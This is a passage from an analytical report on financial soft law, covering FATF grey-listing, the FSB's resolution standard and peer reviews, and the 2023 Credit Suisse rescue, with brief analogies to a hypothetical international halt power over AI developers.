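Like the Key Attributes, the FATF's recommendations are not binding, but the FATF backs them with public lists. As Lagarda and Verastegui (2026) explain in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, the FATF evaluates each country's controls on money laundering and terrorist financing. A country with serious weaknesses that commits to fixing them can go on the grey list, and the FATF then monitors it more closely. A country that does too little and doesn't cooperate can go on the black list.

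Grey-listing works mainly through banks, although it does not itself prohibit any transaction. Banks send money to countries where they have no branch by using accounts at other banks, an arrangement called correspondent banking. Payments involving a grey-listed country require more checks and carry a greater risk of trouble with regulators, so a bank in New York may decide that a small country's business is no longer worth having.

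The economic effect of a listing is hard to measure. The FATF lists countries because their controls are weak, and weak controls may deter investors even without a listing. Banks may also start to withdraw during the evaluation, months before the listing. Lagarda and Verastegui review earlier studies, which disagree. Kudrle (2009) looked at 38 tax havens and found little systematic effect. Collin and colleagues (2016) used monthly data on payment messages and found that listed countries received 7 to 10 per cent fewer payments, with no consistent change in the payments they sent.

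*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold 2021), an IMF working paper, found that capital inflows fall sharply when countries are gray-listed. *The Economic Impact of FATF Grey-Listing*, a review by the law firm White & Case, gives the average fall as 7.6 per cent of GDP.

Lagarda and Verastegui, of the Inter-American Development Bank, tried to isolate the effect of the announcement. They compared flows in the quarters around each listing with an estimate of what would have happened otherwise, and looked for a sudden change at the date of publication. Banking and capital inflows fell by 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP, mostly in emerging and developing economies. This drop is much smaller than the one Kida and Paetzold found, but Lagarda and Verastegui deliberately exclude anything banks did before publication. After a country came off the list, it recovered only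 40 to 70 per cent of the loss. Their estimate is perhaps more useful for judging a public list, since it measures the effect of the listing rather than of the country's underlying problems.

Being listed can thus cost a country money even if no government imposes sanctions. Lagarda and Verastegui say their results do not measure money laundering, so they don't show that listing reduces it. They cite Azinge-Egbiri and colleagues (2025), who argue that listing can trap developing economies in cycles of superficial compliance with real economic costs. De Koker and colleagues (2023) associate listing with lower development aid and less lending by international institutions. The burden also seems to fall mainly on countries that depend on foreign banks, and these countries usually have little influence over the rules.

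### The FSB's own list

The FSB tried something similar before it wrote the Key Attributes. In March 2010 it began examining whether countries followed existing standards on cooperation between financial supervisors. It chose about 60 jurisdictions, including all 24 of its members and others with large financial sectors. If a country's compliance looked weak or uncertain, the FSB would write to its finance minister and propose confidential talks.

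The threats were serious on paper. The FSB warned in *Promoting global adherence to international cooperation and information exchange standards* (2010) that it would publicly name any country that refused to talk by the end of the year. It preferred to begin with advice and technical help. If those failed, its members might impose higher capital requirements on banks operating in the country, make them close their offices there, or prohibit financial transactions with the country.

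The FSB first published its results in November 2011. Its *Global adherence to regulatory and supervisory standards on international cooperation* (2011) lists 41 jurisdictions as having sufficiently strong adherence and 18 as making progress. It lists Venezuela and Libya, whose government had already fallen, as non-cooperative. Both had failed to enter into talks. The FSB put no jurisdictions in its separate category for those that held talks but made too little progress.

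In an update under the same title, the FSB (2014) counted 46 jurisdictions with strong adherence and 13 still working toward it. Venezuela was in neither group, and the FSB had suspended its evaluation of Libya. The harshest measure the FSB reported was a notice advising financial institutions to be careful about doing business in Venezuela. The latest figures on the web page for the FSB's *Initiative on Cooperation and Information Exchange* are also from December 2014.

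Nearly every country cooperated, and some may have done so because of the threat of being blacklisted. But a country could stay off the list for years by continuing to talk. The FSB recorded weaknesses in Russia's supervision of banking, insurance and securities in 2011, and recorded all three again in 2014. Both times it grouped Russia, an FSB member, with the countries taking the recommended steps or making progress. A body that works by consensus will probably find it easier to blacklist an outsider than a member.

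The 2014 update added one measure directly related to resolution, which allowed home authorities to exclude a listed country's officials from the crisis management groups that plan for the failure of particular banks. Exclusion might worry a country that hosts a large foreign bank, but it would also make a coordinated resolution harder.

### How far soft law constrains a state

Legal scholars disagree about how much force these arrangements have. The American law professor Chris Brummer has made the best-known case that their force is considerable. Other lawyers had treated financial standards as a way to coordinate, much as drivers agree which side of the road to use. In *How International Financial Law Works*, Brummer (2010) objected that the rules can favour some countries heavily over others, so the losers may well want to break them. In *Why Soft Law Dominates International Finance*,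 Brummer (2011) also found it puzzling that governments use formal organisations for trade but bodies with an unclear legal status for finance.

States change their laws to meet non-binding financial standards partly because reputation, markets and institutions often make soft law more coercive than it looks, as Brummer argues in *Soft Law and the Global Financial System*. David Zaring goes further and calls the standard-setters' denials that their rules are binding "disingenuous". He points out that almost every bank of any size now has to hold a similar reserve and faces similar supervision wherever it is.

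Pierre-Hugues Verdier is less convinced, arguing in *Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (2009) that national regulators answer mainly to domestic interests. Their informal networks can therefore share information and solve easy problems, but they struggle when an agreement creates losers or gives members a reason to cheat. In *Making the Case for Soft Law* (2012), a favourable review of Brummer's book, Bratton accepts that reputation constrains states but adds that this "only opens the bidding". Jordan argues in *How international finance really works* that lawyers in different countries think about law differently, so they may not understand the same international standard in the same way.

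The evidence best supports Brummer and Zaring when outsiders can easily see whether a country complies and have a reason to care, and both are true of bank capital. A power that officials may never use is harder to observe, so Verdier's doubts are more persuasive there.

### Which states legislated first

Britain's Banking Act became law in February 2009, two months before the G20 set up the FSB. In July 2010, the US Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which gave the FDIC powers over large financial groups as well as insured banks. The FSB adopted the Key Attributes fifteen months later. Its 2013 review found that other countries had also carried out major reforms by then, particularly those the crisis had hit directly.

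The standard therefore largely spread powers that the leading states already held. Bail-in was a partial exception, because the British Act of 2009 did not include a bail-in power and Parliament added one only in 2013. But both countries had already given officials the power to take over a failing bank and sell it without its shareholders' consent before the standard existed.

The order of events also makes the standard's influence harder to measure elsewhere. A government might have changed its law because of the FSB, because it had just rescued its own banks, or because it wanted to do what Britain and the United States had done. Hong Kong is somewhat better evidence, because no bank failed there in 2008 and it still passed a resolution law in 2016 designed around the Key Attributes. Some later reforms were more a response to domestic events. For example, a 2025 British law lets the Bank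 of England use the industry's money to recapitalise a small failing bank, and the FSB describes it as a response to the bank failures of 2023.

Pressure from host authorities depends most on leading states acting first. A regulator in London or New York can hardly penalise a foreign bank because its home country lacks a power that Britain or the United States also lacks. Peer review depends on it less strictly, but Gruenberg's team would have been less persuasive if the FDIC had been asking other countries to pass a law that Congress had refused to pass. The G20's promise was also easier to make because two of its most influential members had already done much of what it promised.

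The EU directive is different, because EU institutions could have bound their member states even without an American law to copy. IMF and World Bank staff can also assess countries against any standard that governments accept, although an assessment alone rarely makes a rich country change its laws.

Simmons takes a leading state's adoption of a new rule as given and does not explain it. In banking the explanation is fairly simple, since both countries had just seen what happened without resolution powers. If the FSB's approach were applied to AI before any leading state had enacted halt powers, it would start without the example that made much of the pressure in banking effective.

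## What the peer reviews found

The FSB published its first review of members' resolution laws in April 2013, eighteen months after it adopted the Key Attributes. It has since reviewed parts of the standard three more times, and regularly reports which powers national authorities say they hold. Most members now have the basic powers over banks. They adopted other powers much more slowly, and a few countries still haven't finished.

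### The first review, in 2013

Martin Gruenberg's team took most of its evidence from a questionnaire that member jurisdictions filled in about their own laws, with most of the questions drawn from a draft of the FSB's handbook for assessors. The team compared the answers for each attribute and across banks, insurers, securities firms and financial infrastructure such as clearing houses. It focused mainly on the scope of the law, the resolution authority, its powers and its funding. It left out the crisis management groups and the written agreements between authorities, which apply only to the largest firms.

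Every jurisdiction could use at least some of the powers in attribute 3 on a failing bank. But the FSB reported that few had given an administrative authority all of them. In some countries, a resolution needed the approval of a court, or the cooperation of the failing bank or its shareholders, who had little reason to cooperate because they stood to lose their investment. In others, an administrator carried out the sale, and the resolution authority could not necessarily direct the administrator.

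Very few authorities could both write down a failing bank's debts and convert them into shares. Most either had no power to pause the cancellation of financial contracts or had one without suitable safeguards. Most also lacked the power to make a healthy bank reorganise solely to make it easier to resolve.

The reviewers saw a major weakness in how countries treated each other's decisions. If a bank's home authority writes off a bond that the bank issued under another country's law, a bondholder can sue there for full repayment, and the local court may have no quick way to give effect to the write-off. Very few jurisdictions had a fast procedure for this. Few had clear legal provisions for sharing confidential information with foreign resolution authorities either, so home and host officials could hardly plan together for a bank's failure.

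Powers over other kinds of firm were less developed. When it announced the results, the FSB (2013) noted that most jurisdictions could not take control of a failed firm's parent company and had no authority that could resolve a clearing house. Insurers were a partial exception, since nearly every country could transfer a failing insurer's policies or put it into run-off, although in several countries only a court-appointed administrator or liquidator could do so.

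The questionnaire also showed that countries disagreed about what counted as a resolution regime. Many reported that they could achieve some of the standard's aims with their ordinary supervisory powers. The reviewers found it difficult to draw firm conclusions from these answers and asked the FSB for clearer guidance. The 2016 handbook settled much of the disagreement. Under it, a power counts only if it works without the bank's consent.

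### Bank powers in 2016 and planning in 2019

For the second, narrower review, a team under Fernando Restoy, deputy governor of the Bank of Spain, examined only the banking sector. According to the FSB (2016), only some members had a comprehensive set of powers by then. They were mainly the home countries of global systemically important banks, which the FSB lists because their failure could harm the world financial system.

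The three powers missing most often were bail-in, the pause on cancelling contracts, and the power to make other companies in the same group keep supplying essential services to the failed bank. Reforms then under way would fill some of these gaps but not all.

More countries had made progress with recovery planning than with resolution planning. Only nine of the 24 jurisdictions had an explicit statutory power to make banks improve their resolvability, as attribute 10.5 requires. The difference is understandable, since a recovery plan describes how a bank would save itself and takes mainly staff time to write. But an order to sell a division or leave a line of business costs the bank's owners money, and the crisis it prepares for may never come.

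The review team asked members to introduce the missing powers. Members had until December 2016 to tell the FSB what they had done or planned to do, and by when.

The third review, in 2019, covered resolution planning for every domestic bank whose failure could damage the wider financial system. Stefan Gannon of the Hong Kong Monetary Authority led it. The FSB (2019) found that most members had adopted a framework for resolution planning. Planning was most advanced for the global systemically important banks and in their home countries. For smaller banks, countries differed in which ones they planned for, how often they reviewed the plans and what the plans contained.

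Much of the advice in 2019 was practical. Gannon's team wanted authorities to write playbooks with step-by-step instructions for carrying out a resolution, and to do more work on funding and on valuing a failed bank quickly. Like the reviewers in 2013 and 2016, the team also recommended that members give themselves the power to make banks easier to resolve.

### Where bank laws stood in September 2025

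In January 2026 the FSB published a table of bank resolution laws as they stood on 30 September 2025. It covers the FSB's 24 national members and Sweden, which belongs only to the FSB's steering group on resolution. The table records the status of eight powers or requirements in each country, along with any reforms under way. The FSB concludes that the basic frameworks are mostly in place but notes many exceptions.

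| Power or requirement | Reforms still under development | Other limits the FSB notes |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer or sell a failing bank's business | None | India: does not cover state-owned banks |
| Set up a bridge bank | Brazil, Türkiye | None that leaves the power clearly incomplete |
| Bail-in | Brazil, Korea, Türkiye | China, Singapore: generally excludes senior debt. Japan: conversion into shares unclear |
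| Pause the cancellation of contracts | Brazil, Türkiye | None |
| Act on a bank's holding company | Russia (2021 information) | Canada: has no bank holding companies |
| Recovery planning | None | None |
| Resolution planning | Türkiye | China: still to write plans for banks that matter mainly at home |
| Make a bank easier to resolve | Brazil, Türkiye | Argentina, Brazil, China, Mexico, Saudi Arabia: supervisors hold some powers, for varying purposes |

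The middle column omits any country that lacks a power and has published no proposal to adopt it, so its entries are a minimum. Saudi Arabia's resolution law came into force in 2021 but still needs detailed rules to be complete, which affects most of the powers in the table.

The exception for India is larger than it looks, because its state-owned banks include the State Bank of India, the country's biggest. The government can presumably restructure a bank it owns without a special power, but it would have to act as an owner, with public money at stake, a situation that resolution laws are supposed to prevent.

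The limits in China and Singapore can matter a lot in a severe failure. Take the simplified bank from the earlier examples, which has lost 15 and has assets of 85 against deposits of 70 and bonds of 20. Suppose 5 of the bonds are subordinated and 15 senior. Cancelling the shares absorbs the first 10 of the loss, and writing off the subordinated bonds absorbs the other 5. The bank then has assets of 85 and owes 85, so it has no capital. In a full bail-in, the authority would then turn 8 of the senior bonds into shares. If the law protects senior debt, the 8 of new capital has to come from a buyer, the rest of the industry or the government. The limit is less of a problem when banks have issued plenty of subordinated debt, or senior debt whose own terms allow conversion.

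### The slower record for insurers

A second table, on insurance law in the 24 national members, shows more basic gaps. Germany, Italy and Spain have not formally designated a resolution authority for insurers, but expect to do so when they put the EU's new directive into national law. Britain doesn't have one either, although its insurance supervisor and courts hold some of the powers. South Africa has passed reforms covering six of the table's seven items, but they are not yet in force. Spain is developing reforms for all seven.

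FSB members also reported only 17 insurers that are subject to resolution planning in line with the standard, from just eight jurisdictions. The FSB points out that an insurer not among the 17 may still be well prepared. By comparison, all 29 banks on the FSB's list of global systemically important banks at the end of 2024 went through its latest round of resolvability assessments.

The standard has covered insurers from the start, so its wording doesn't explain the delay, although detailed guidance for them came only in 2014. Governments may also have felt less urgency because most policyholders, unlike depositors, can't withdraw their money overnight. The Netherlands adopted a resolution framework for insurers in 2019 and Singapore added a form of bail-in at the end of 2024, both without an EU directive or a recent crisis to force them.

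### What the tables cannot show

The FSB based both tables largely on what national authorities reported about their own laws, and it warns that they are not a full or independent assessment. It adds that a country may fail to carry out an effective resolution even with all the powers, or succeed without some of them.

A weakness of self-reporting is that officials may read their own law generously, and nobody has tested many of these powers in a crisis or in court. However, the FSB does not accept every answer. For example, it had doubts about Japan's version of bail-in.

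The choice of columns may be a bigger problem. The bank table draws on parts of attributes 1, 3, 4, 10 and 11. It has no column for whether a country's courts would recognise a foreign resolution, which the reviewers had called a major weakness in 2013. It also omits the authority's independence and its access to money. A country could meet every criterion in the table and still be unable to enforce its decisions abroad. Elsewhere in the same report, the FSB lists cross-border legal recognition of transfers and other resolution measures among the matters that still need attention.

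What governments have done with failing banks is a useful check on the tables. The FSB also lists selected cases since 2016 in which a bank with assets of more than $10 billion went into resolution or received public help. Only two of the six largest went into resolution, and both were American:

| Bank | Home country | What the authorities did |
|---|---|---|
| Credit Suisse | Switzerland | State-guaranteed liquidity, a write-down of its riskiest bonds and a sale (2023) |
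| First Republic | United States | Resolution and a sale to JPMorgan Chase (2023) |
| Silicon Valley Bank | United States | Resolution through a bridge bank, then a sale (2023) |
| Hengfeng Bank | China | Investment by a sovereign wealth fund (2019) |
| Monte dei Paschi di Siena | Italy | A €15 billion liquidity guarantee and €5.4 billion of capital (2016–17) |
| NORD/LB | Germany | €2.8 billion from its public owners, plus capital relief (2019) |

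The Italian and German cases show most clearly that a law does not prove what a government will do. Both countries had to have bail-in rules by January 2016, and both then supported a large bank with public money. European law permits some support of this kind, and the FSB describes the German investment as on market terms. Still, a creditor of a large European bank could reasonably conclude that bail-in was only one of the possible outcomes. Even at Silicon Valley Bank, the US authorities made an exception to protect every depositor, including those with deposits above the insured limit. They are recovering the cost from other banks.

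The 2013 reviewers also warned that a law which looks good on paper will be ineffective if the resolution authority lacks expert staff and adequate resources. They added that nobody could verify this "in a desktop exercise such as the peer review".

The FSB's resolvability assessments come closer to answering the question. Every two years, the home authority of each global systemically important bank assesses how ready the bank is for resolution and discusses the result with the main host authorities. This is still self-assessment, but foreign officials who would suffer from a failed resolution can question it. In the latest round, the authorities were broadly satisfied with the banks' progress, and some had held joint cross-border crisis exercises. They still reported difficulties with cross-border bail-in and with winding down trading books.

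Practice can lag far behind the law. Some of the banks had cut the time they need to report their cash position to less than two days, which the FSB counts as an improvement. But in a one-day run like that on Silicon Valley Bank UK, an authority that waits two days for figures may get them too late to act.

### What outside assessors and an index add

The 2013 reviewers left assessing operational capacity to the IMF and the World Bank, whose staff visit the countries they assess. The staff can interview the officials who would run a resolution, ask to see their plans and find out how many people they have. They can also examine a country's law in more detail than a questionnaire allows.

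The IMF's 2019 assessment of French insurance law, which the FSB cites in its insurance table, is an example of this legal work. France had given itself a broad set of new tools, including transfers and bridge institutions, but no bail-in power. The French constitution did not seem to prevent France from adding one, but EU law lacked certain exemptions, so creditors might be able to challenge a bail-in of an insurer in court. A reader who saw only "not implemented" in a table would learn that the power was missing, but not that a French law might not be enough to create it.

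These assessments are thorough but infrequent. The FSB was still citing the French assessment more than six years later, by which time the EU had adopted its directive on failing insurers. Annual self-reports are more current, so the two methods work best together.

The FSB tried to measure progress in another way in its 2021 evaluation of the "too big to fail" reforms, which were meant to end the expectation that governments would always rescue the largest banks. It scored each jurisdiction's reforms on a resolution reform index, which economists could use to test whether banks and markets behaved differently where reform had gone further.

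A score makes that kind of statistical work possible, but it can hide which power is missing. Suppose a simple index awards one point for each of the eight items in the 2025 bank table. A country that lacks only recovery planning scores seven, and so does a country that lacks only the power to sell a failing bank. The first could probably resolve a bank over a weekend without much trouble, while the second might get stuck early in the process. An index can give some powers more weight, but then somebody has to decide how much each power matters before anyone has used it.

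The same difficulty would arise with AI. An authority might have the power to order a developer to stop, to inspect its data centres and to demand its records, and so score well on any index. But if its powers did not extend to computing that the developer rents abroad, an order to stop might achieve very little.

### Who could lend to a bank in resolution

By 2025 the FSB thought the remaining problems lay more in carrying out the standard than in its content. In its October 2025 interim report on the financial reforms that the G20 agreed after the 2008 crisis, it noted real progress on resolution. The largest banks had to hold enough debt to absorb losses, and crisis management groups were in place. But many countries had not fully adopted arrangements for funding a bank in resolution, and the practical work needed for bail-in was running late.

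A bail-in restores a bank's solvency but gives it no cash, so the bank may still need funding to meet customers' withdrawals. Attribute 6 covers temporary public funding for this situation. The FSB chose it as the subject of a fourth review. The terms of reference, *Thematic Peer Review on Public Sector Backstop Funding Mechanisms* (2026), describe such funding as a last resort.

The results came out on 9 October 2026, and they were harsher than the tables published that January. The reviewers graded 19 jurisdictions and found only four fully compliant: the United States, Britain, Japan and Hong Kong. Colliander (2026) reports in *EU:s krisfond får underbetyg* that the EU's banking union received the second-lowest grade, "materially non-compliant". Brazil, China, Saudi Arabia, Switzerland and Türkiye received the same grade.

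The banking union, which shares a resolution authority and a rescue fund, did well on much of the review. It received top marks for protecting taxpayers from losses and for the conditions it attaches to support, and it could pay out quickly. Its weakness was the size of the shared fund, which held a little over €81 billion at the start of the year and had no arrangement for drawing on public money beyond that. The fund could try to borrow from investors, but it has no credit rating and would be selling bonds in the middle of a crisis.

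Colliander compares the fund with Nordea, a bank whose balance sheet is almost nine times as large. That overstates the shortfall, since a bank in trouble needs to replace the money that leaves, not its entire balance sheet. A better comparison is probably Credit Suisse, for which the Swiss government guaranteed up to 100 billion francs of liquidity. A single case of that size could use up the European fund.

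The euro countries had already negotiated a solution, in which their joint bailout fund, the European Stability Mechanism, would lend the resolution fund up to €68 billion. The reviewers gave the banking union no credit for this because they counted only arrangements already in law. The loan depends on a treaty change that every euro country has to ratify, and Italy has not done so. This lets one country block the loan, whereas no single country could block the directive that the EU used to impose bail-in on its members.

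China's gaps were wider. The Chinese financial news outlet Caixin reported in *FSB评估全球银行危机处置机制 多地获“重大不合规”评级* (2026) that the country was also materially non-compliant on the credibility of its funding and on its protection against moral hazard, the tendency of banks to take more risk when they expect help. Its deposit insurance and financial stability funds were both below their target sizes. The central bank could in principle lend to the deposit insurance fund, but the authorities had not finished working out how. China was largely compliant on recovering public money afterwards.

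A country's standing depends heavily on which attribute is under review. The FSB still doubts Japan's version of bail-in, but Japan passed the funding review in full. Japan has long been ready to put public money into its banks, so it has developed ways of doing it.

### Which powers took longest to spread

The power to sell a failing bank's business spread most easily. It was not among the powers most often missing in 2016, and no country was developing a reform of it in 2025. Some countries had been selling failed banks for decades, so meeting the standard often meant extending a familiar practice. The same is probably true of run-off for insurers, which was already common in 2013.

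Bail-in was a newer power and took longer to adopt. Very few authorities had the full power in 2013, and it was still one of the most common gaps in 2016. An undated article from the trade publication Risk.net, *Too-big-to-fail resolution regimes found wanting*, reports an FSB finding that 14 of its 24 member countries lacked it. Fourteen years after the FSB adopted the standard, at least three members were still preparing their laws, and others had versions that were narrower or open to doubt. Members were also slow to adopt the pause on cancelling contracts, but fewer gaps remained by the end.

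Members were at first even slower to adopt the power to make a healthy bank change its business. Five years after the standard, 15 of the 24 had no explicit law for it, and in 2025 several relied on general supervisory powers without it being clear that these were enough. As far as the reviews show, recognition of foreign resolutions and access to public funding have also lagged. Both depend on people outside the resolution authority, such as a foreign judge or another country's parliament.

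A halt power for AI would resemble the slower cases. It would apply to companies that may be solvent and highly profitable, most countries would have little practice to build on, and it would often need help from abroad. If it spread at the same rate as attribute 10.5, only a minority of states would have it after five years, and AI systems can change greatly in that time.

The banking record is more encouraging about which states would be in that minority. By 2016 the home countries of the largest banks, whose laws mattered most, had generally gone further than the rest. Frontier AI development is concentrated in even fewer places, so a standard could be useful long before most of the world had adopted it, but only if both the United States and China adopted it early. In banking, the United States had most of the powers before the standard existed, while China still has a partial bail-in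 power and a poor grade for funding.

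## Credit Suisse in 2023: a power that was ready and not used

The FSB's tables record whether a country holds a power in law. The country may still be unable to use it when it is needed, because it lacks the money, the paperwork or the help of a foreign authority, or its officials may decide not to use it. Credit Suisse, which was Switzerland's second-largest bank, shows that a power can be ready and still go unused. It is the only global systemically important bank to have failed since the FSB adopted the Key Attributes.

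### Nine months of preparation

Clients had been losing confidence in Credit Suisse for years. According to the Swiss Parliamentary Investigation Committee's report, *Conduct of federal authorities in the context of the Credit Suisse crisis* (2024), the bank made a net loss of 32.3 billion francs from 2012 to 2022. In October 2022, rumours about its solvency spread on social media, and clients withdrew as much as 12 to 15 billion francs a day. The bank got through that month on its own cash reserves.

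The Swiss Financial Market Supervisory Authority (FINMA) supervises and resolves banks. The Financial Stability Board's *2023 Bank Failures* (2023) recounts that FINMA started intensive meetings of Credit Suisse's crisis management group in summer 2022. FINMA valued the bank for a bail-in in November 2022 and again in March 2023. It drafted a resolution order in German and gave foreign authorities English translations so they could prepare to recognise it. It found that no ordinary savers were known to hold the bonds it would convert. At first FINMA would have needed seven to ten days to carry out a resolution, but it cut this to five.

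The second run began on Wednesday 15 March 2023, a few days after Silicon Valley Bank failed in California. The chairman of the Saudi National Bank, Credit Suisse's largest shareholder, had said publicly that his bank would invest no more. Credit Suisse asked the Swiss National Bank, the central bank, for help. That evening the central bank and FINMA announced that Credit Suisse still met its capital and liquidity requirements. By Sunday FINMA considered Credit Suisse no longer viable, because it was running out of cash.

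FINMA had sent near-final documents to the crisis management group on Saturday morning. Under the plan, shareholders and holders of the riskiest bonds, known as Additional Tier 1 or AT1 bonds, would have lost everything. More than 50 billion francs of other debt would have become shares. Credit Suisse would have reopened on Monday under new managers. Its core capital, roughly the shareholders' money, would have been about 44 per cent of its risk-weighted assets, about three times the usual level for a large bank.

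The ratio would have been so high because the bank was short of cash and confidence rather than capital. FINMA could have converted fewer bonds and still reopened the bank. But restructuring would have been expensive, and if the new capital had run out before clients came back, bankruptcy would have been the only option left.

### The sale to UBS

The Swiss authorities had considered nationalising Credit Suisse but rejected the idea early on. The remaining options were the prepared resolution and a sale to UBS, the country's largest bank, which had been negotiating with Credit Suisse in parallel. The two banks reached an agreement on Sunday 19 March, and the authorities chose the sale over resolution.

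| | Prepared resolution | Sale to UBS |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | Lose everything | Receive 3 billion francs in UBS shares |
| AT1 bonds (about 16 billion francs) | Written off | Written off |
| Other bail-in debt (over 50 billion) | Becomes shares | Unaffected |
| Government | Guarantees up to 100 billion of central bank lending | The same, plus up to 9 billion of losses after UBS bears the first 5 billion |
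| Emergency law | For the guaranteed lending | For the lending, the shareholders' votes and, in part, the bond write-off |

The government used emergency decrees to stop the shareholders of both banks from voting on the merger. In a resolution, FINMA could have overridden Credit Suisse's shareholders without a decree. But no resolution authority can override the shareholders of a healthy buyer, and the Key Attributes don't ask for such a power.

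The authorities thought a sale had the best chance of calming clients by Monday morning. They worried about imposing losses on 50 billion francs of bonds in a market already nervous about American banks. In *The need for reform after the demise of Credit Suisse* (2023), a report commissioned by the Swiss finance ministry, the Expert Group on Banking Stability agreed that the sale was simpler and restored confidence quickly.

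The sale calmed the markets. UBS gave up the loss guarantee in August 2023, and the government made about 200 million francs on its guarantees. The government could not have counted on that in March, when it put public money at risk.

### Whether the plan would have worked

One obstacle to the prepared resolution was that a bail-in provides no cash. The FSB had recommended in 2016 that countries set up public lending for banks in resolution, and FINMA and the central bank wanted it by 2018 at the latest. The Parliamentary Investigation Committee blames the Federal Council, the Swiss government, for not settling the outline of a bill until spring 2022. Parliament had not passed the bill when Credit Suisse failed.

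The government was able to create the facility by emergency decree within days because officials had already worked out the details. The expert group points out that every option needed emergency law because the facility had to be created this way. The prepared plan would also have required some improvised law, though less than the sale did.

American securities law was harder to deal with, because no Swiss decree could change it. US investors held a significant share of the debt that FINMA would have converted. US law treats converting a bond into a share as selling the investor a new security, even if the bond is denominated in francs and governed by Swiss or English law. The issuer must either register the sale with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which requires a prospectus and audited accounts, or qualify for an exemption.

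The most likely exemption covers a company that exchanges its own bonds for its own shares, deals only with its existing bondholders and pays nobody to solicit them. The SEC does not confirm in advance that an exemption applies, so Credit Suisse had to rely on its American lawyers. Anti-fraud rules would also have required accurate information about the bank's new condition. SEC staff doubted that a bank could put this together over a weekend without earlier preparation.

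FINMA had found an approach that it expected to satisfy both Swiss and US law, but nobody knows whether it would have done so. FINMA invited the SEC to join the planning only in November 2022, and the SEC's commissioners then had to approve the terms. According to the FSB, a new task force brought resolution and market authorities together in 2025 to work on carrying out bail-ins.

### Two readings of the weekend

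The FSB concluded that its framework was sound because it gave the Swiss authorities an "executable alternative" to the solution they preferred. The foreign authorities had confirmed they were ready to support a resolution, and FINMA has said it would have gone ahead with one that Sunday if the merger talks had failed. Although no resolution took place, the preparatory work on valuation and cash reporting helped the authorities manage the crisis.

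The opposite reading is that a power isn't credible if the authorities holding it avoid using it in the case it was built for. Credit Suisse was a huge cross-border bank with plenty of debt to convert, and its supervisors had months of warning. Creditors may reasonably wonder when authorities would use a bail-in if they didn't use one then. The Expert Group on Banking Stability left open whether the plan could have worked, or whether officials judged it unrealistic or too risky.

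Good evidence supports the FSB's narrower claim that a resolution was ready. Its broader confidence is less convincing because the FSB was reviewing its own standard, in consultation with the authorities involved, and its members approved the text. The FSB also reports finding no remaining material obstacles, which is hard to reconcile with the SEC staff's view that a bail-in would have faced legal challenges.

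It is just as hard to show that the Swiss authorities were wrong. They feared that a bail-in would set off a wider crisis, and the parliamentary inquiry credits them with preventing one. Most of the people the expert group interviewed, including foreign officials and private institutions, thought the danger was considerably less serious. Thirteen large investors told the FSB that the market had generally expected a resolution in which bondholders took losses. If they remembered correctly four months later, investors had more confidence in the power than the authorities did.

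FINMA regards resolution as a last resort, to be used only if nothing else would stabilise the bank equally well. This is a defensible rule for a drastic power, but it means that FINMA will tend to choose a sale over the resolution plan whenever there is a plausible buyer. The parliamentary inquiry found that FINMA was similarly reluctant in its ordinary supervision. FINMA sent Credit Suisse letters asking for improvements, repeated some of the requests for years, and very rarely issued a formal order.

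### The bondholders go to court

In the sale to UBS, AT1 bondholders received nothing while shareholders received something, although shareholders normally bear losses first. About 3,000 of the bondholders challenged FINMA's order in some 360 cases.

The Swiss Federal Administrative Court's *Unlawful write-off of AT1 capital instruments* (2025) announced that the court had annulled the order in the first of these cases. The terms of the bonds allowed a write-off after certain events, and FINMA argued that the government's support was one of them. The court disagreed because the bank still had enough capital and the support had supplied only cash. It also found no statutory power clear enough to justify taking the bondholders' property, and held that the emergency provision the government had added that same Sunday was unconstitutional.

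FINMA (2025) said it would appeal to the Federal Supreme Court, and defended the write-off as part of the overall rescue. In March 2026 the Supreme Court refused to let three investors see FINMA's discussions with UBS, as Bloomberg Law's *Credit Suisse AT1 Holders Lose Bid to See Confidential Files* (2026) reports. The main appeal was still pending on 22 October 2026, according to *Bundesgericht stützt Streichung der CS-Boni* (2026), a commentary in the Swiss business magazine Bilanz. The lower court has not yet decided whether to reverse the write-off itself.

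The government has done better in related cases. The Supreme Court rejected a shareholder's claim for damages and accepted that the conditions for emergency law existed in March 2023, although Bilanz's *Bundesgericht stützt Bundesrat bei CS-Notrecht* (2026) notes that the court left some questions open. In October 2026 the court ruled that the finance ministry had lawfully cancelled senior managers' bonuses. The lower court had read the law as allowing the government only to suspend them, which the Supreme Court found too narrow. These decisions probably help FINMA, although cancelling an unpaid bonus differs from writing off a bond that an investor has bought.

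The write-off would have been easier to defend in a resolution. The shareholders would have lost everything first, and FINMA would have been using powers that parliament had given it for the purpose. Attribute 5's preference for compensation over reversal also applies only to resolution measures, so it didn't cover the write-off, which the Swiss authorities carried out outside resolution. More than three years after the weekend, they still don't know whether the write-off, one of their main decisions, was legal.

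### The Swiss reforms of 2025 and 2026

Switzerland cannot easily repeat the sale, because UBS no longer has a large Swiss rival that could buy it. The expert group concluded that resolution now has to work.

In June 2025 the Federal Council proposed changing the law to set stricter capital requirements for large banks with foreign subsidiaries. It also wanted banks to prepare more collateral in advance so that they could borrow from central banks. FINMA would be able to intervene earlier, fine banks, and impose extra capital and liquidity requirements on those that prepared badly for a crisis. The government also wanted more than one resolution option to be ready and legally secure. In 2023 FINMA had planned only for a bail-in. It had not prepared to sell the whole of Credit Suisse to a private buyer through resolution, because the bank was so large and complex.

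The government put a first set of measures out for public consultation in summer 2025 and planned to present most of the remaining drafts in summer 2026. The public lending facility was still before parliament at the end of 2024, nearly two years after the government needed it.

### Nineteen banks since 2016

Credit Suisse alone is not much evidence. The FSB lists 19 bank resolutions and rescues since 2016, the six largest of which appear in an earlier table. The FSB does not sort them, but its descriptions suggest three groups.

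| What the authorities did | Banks |
|---|---|
| Resolution without public capital (5) | Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic (United States); Banco Popular (Spain); Sberbank Europe (EU) |
| Resolution or a similar takeover, with public money or guarantees (5) | Otkritie, Promsvyazbank and B&N Bank (Russia); Baoshang Bank (China); Yes Bank (India) |
| Public support without resolution (9) | Credit Suisse (Switzerland); Monte dei Paschi, Carige, Banca Popolare di Vicenza and Veneto Banca (Italy); NORD/LB (Germany); Hengfeng, Jinzhou and Harbin (China) |

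Some of these are judgement calls. Yes Bank, for example, got a new board and a government-approved reconstruction, with much of the money coming from a state-owned bank. The list is also selective, omitting Silicon Valley Bank UK, which was large enough to qualify and would have been a sixth case in the top row. Even so, public money or guarantees were involved in 14 of the 19 cases, and nearly half the banks never went into resolution.

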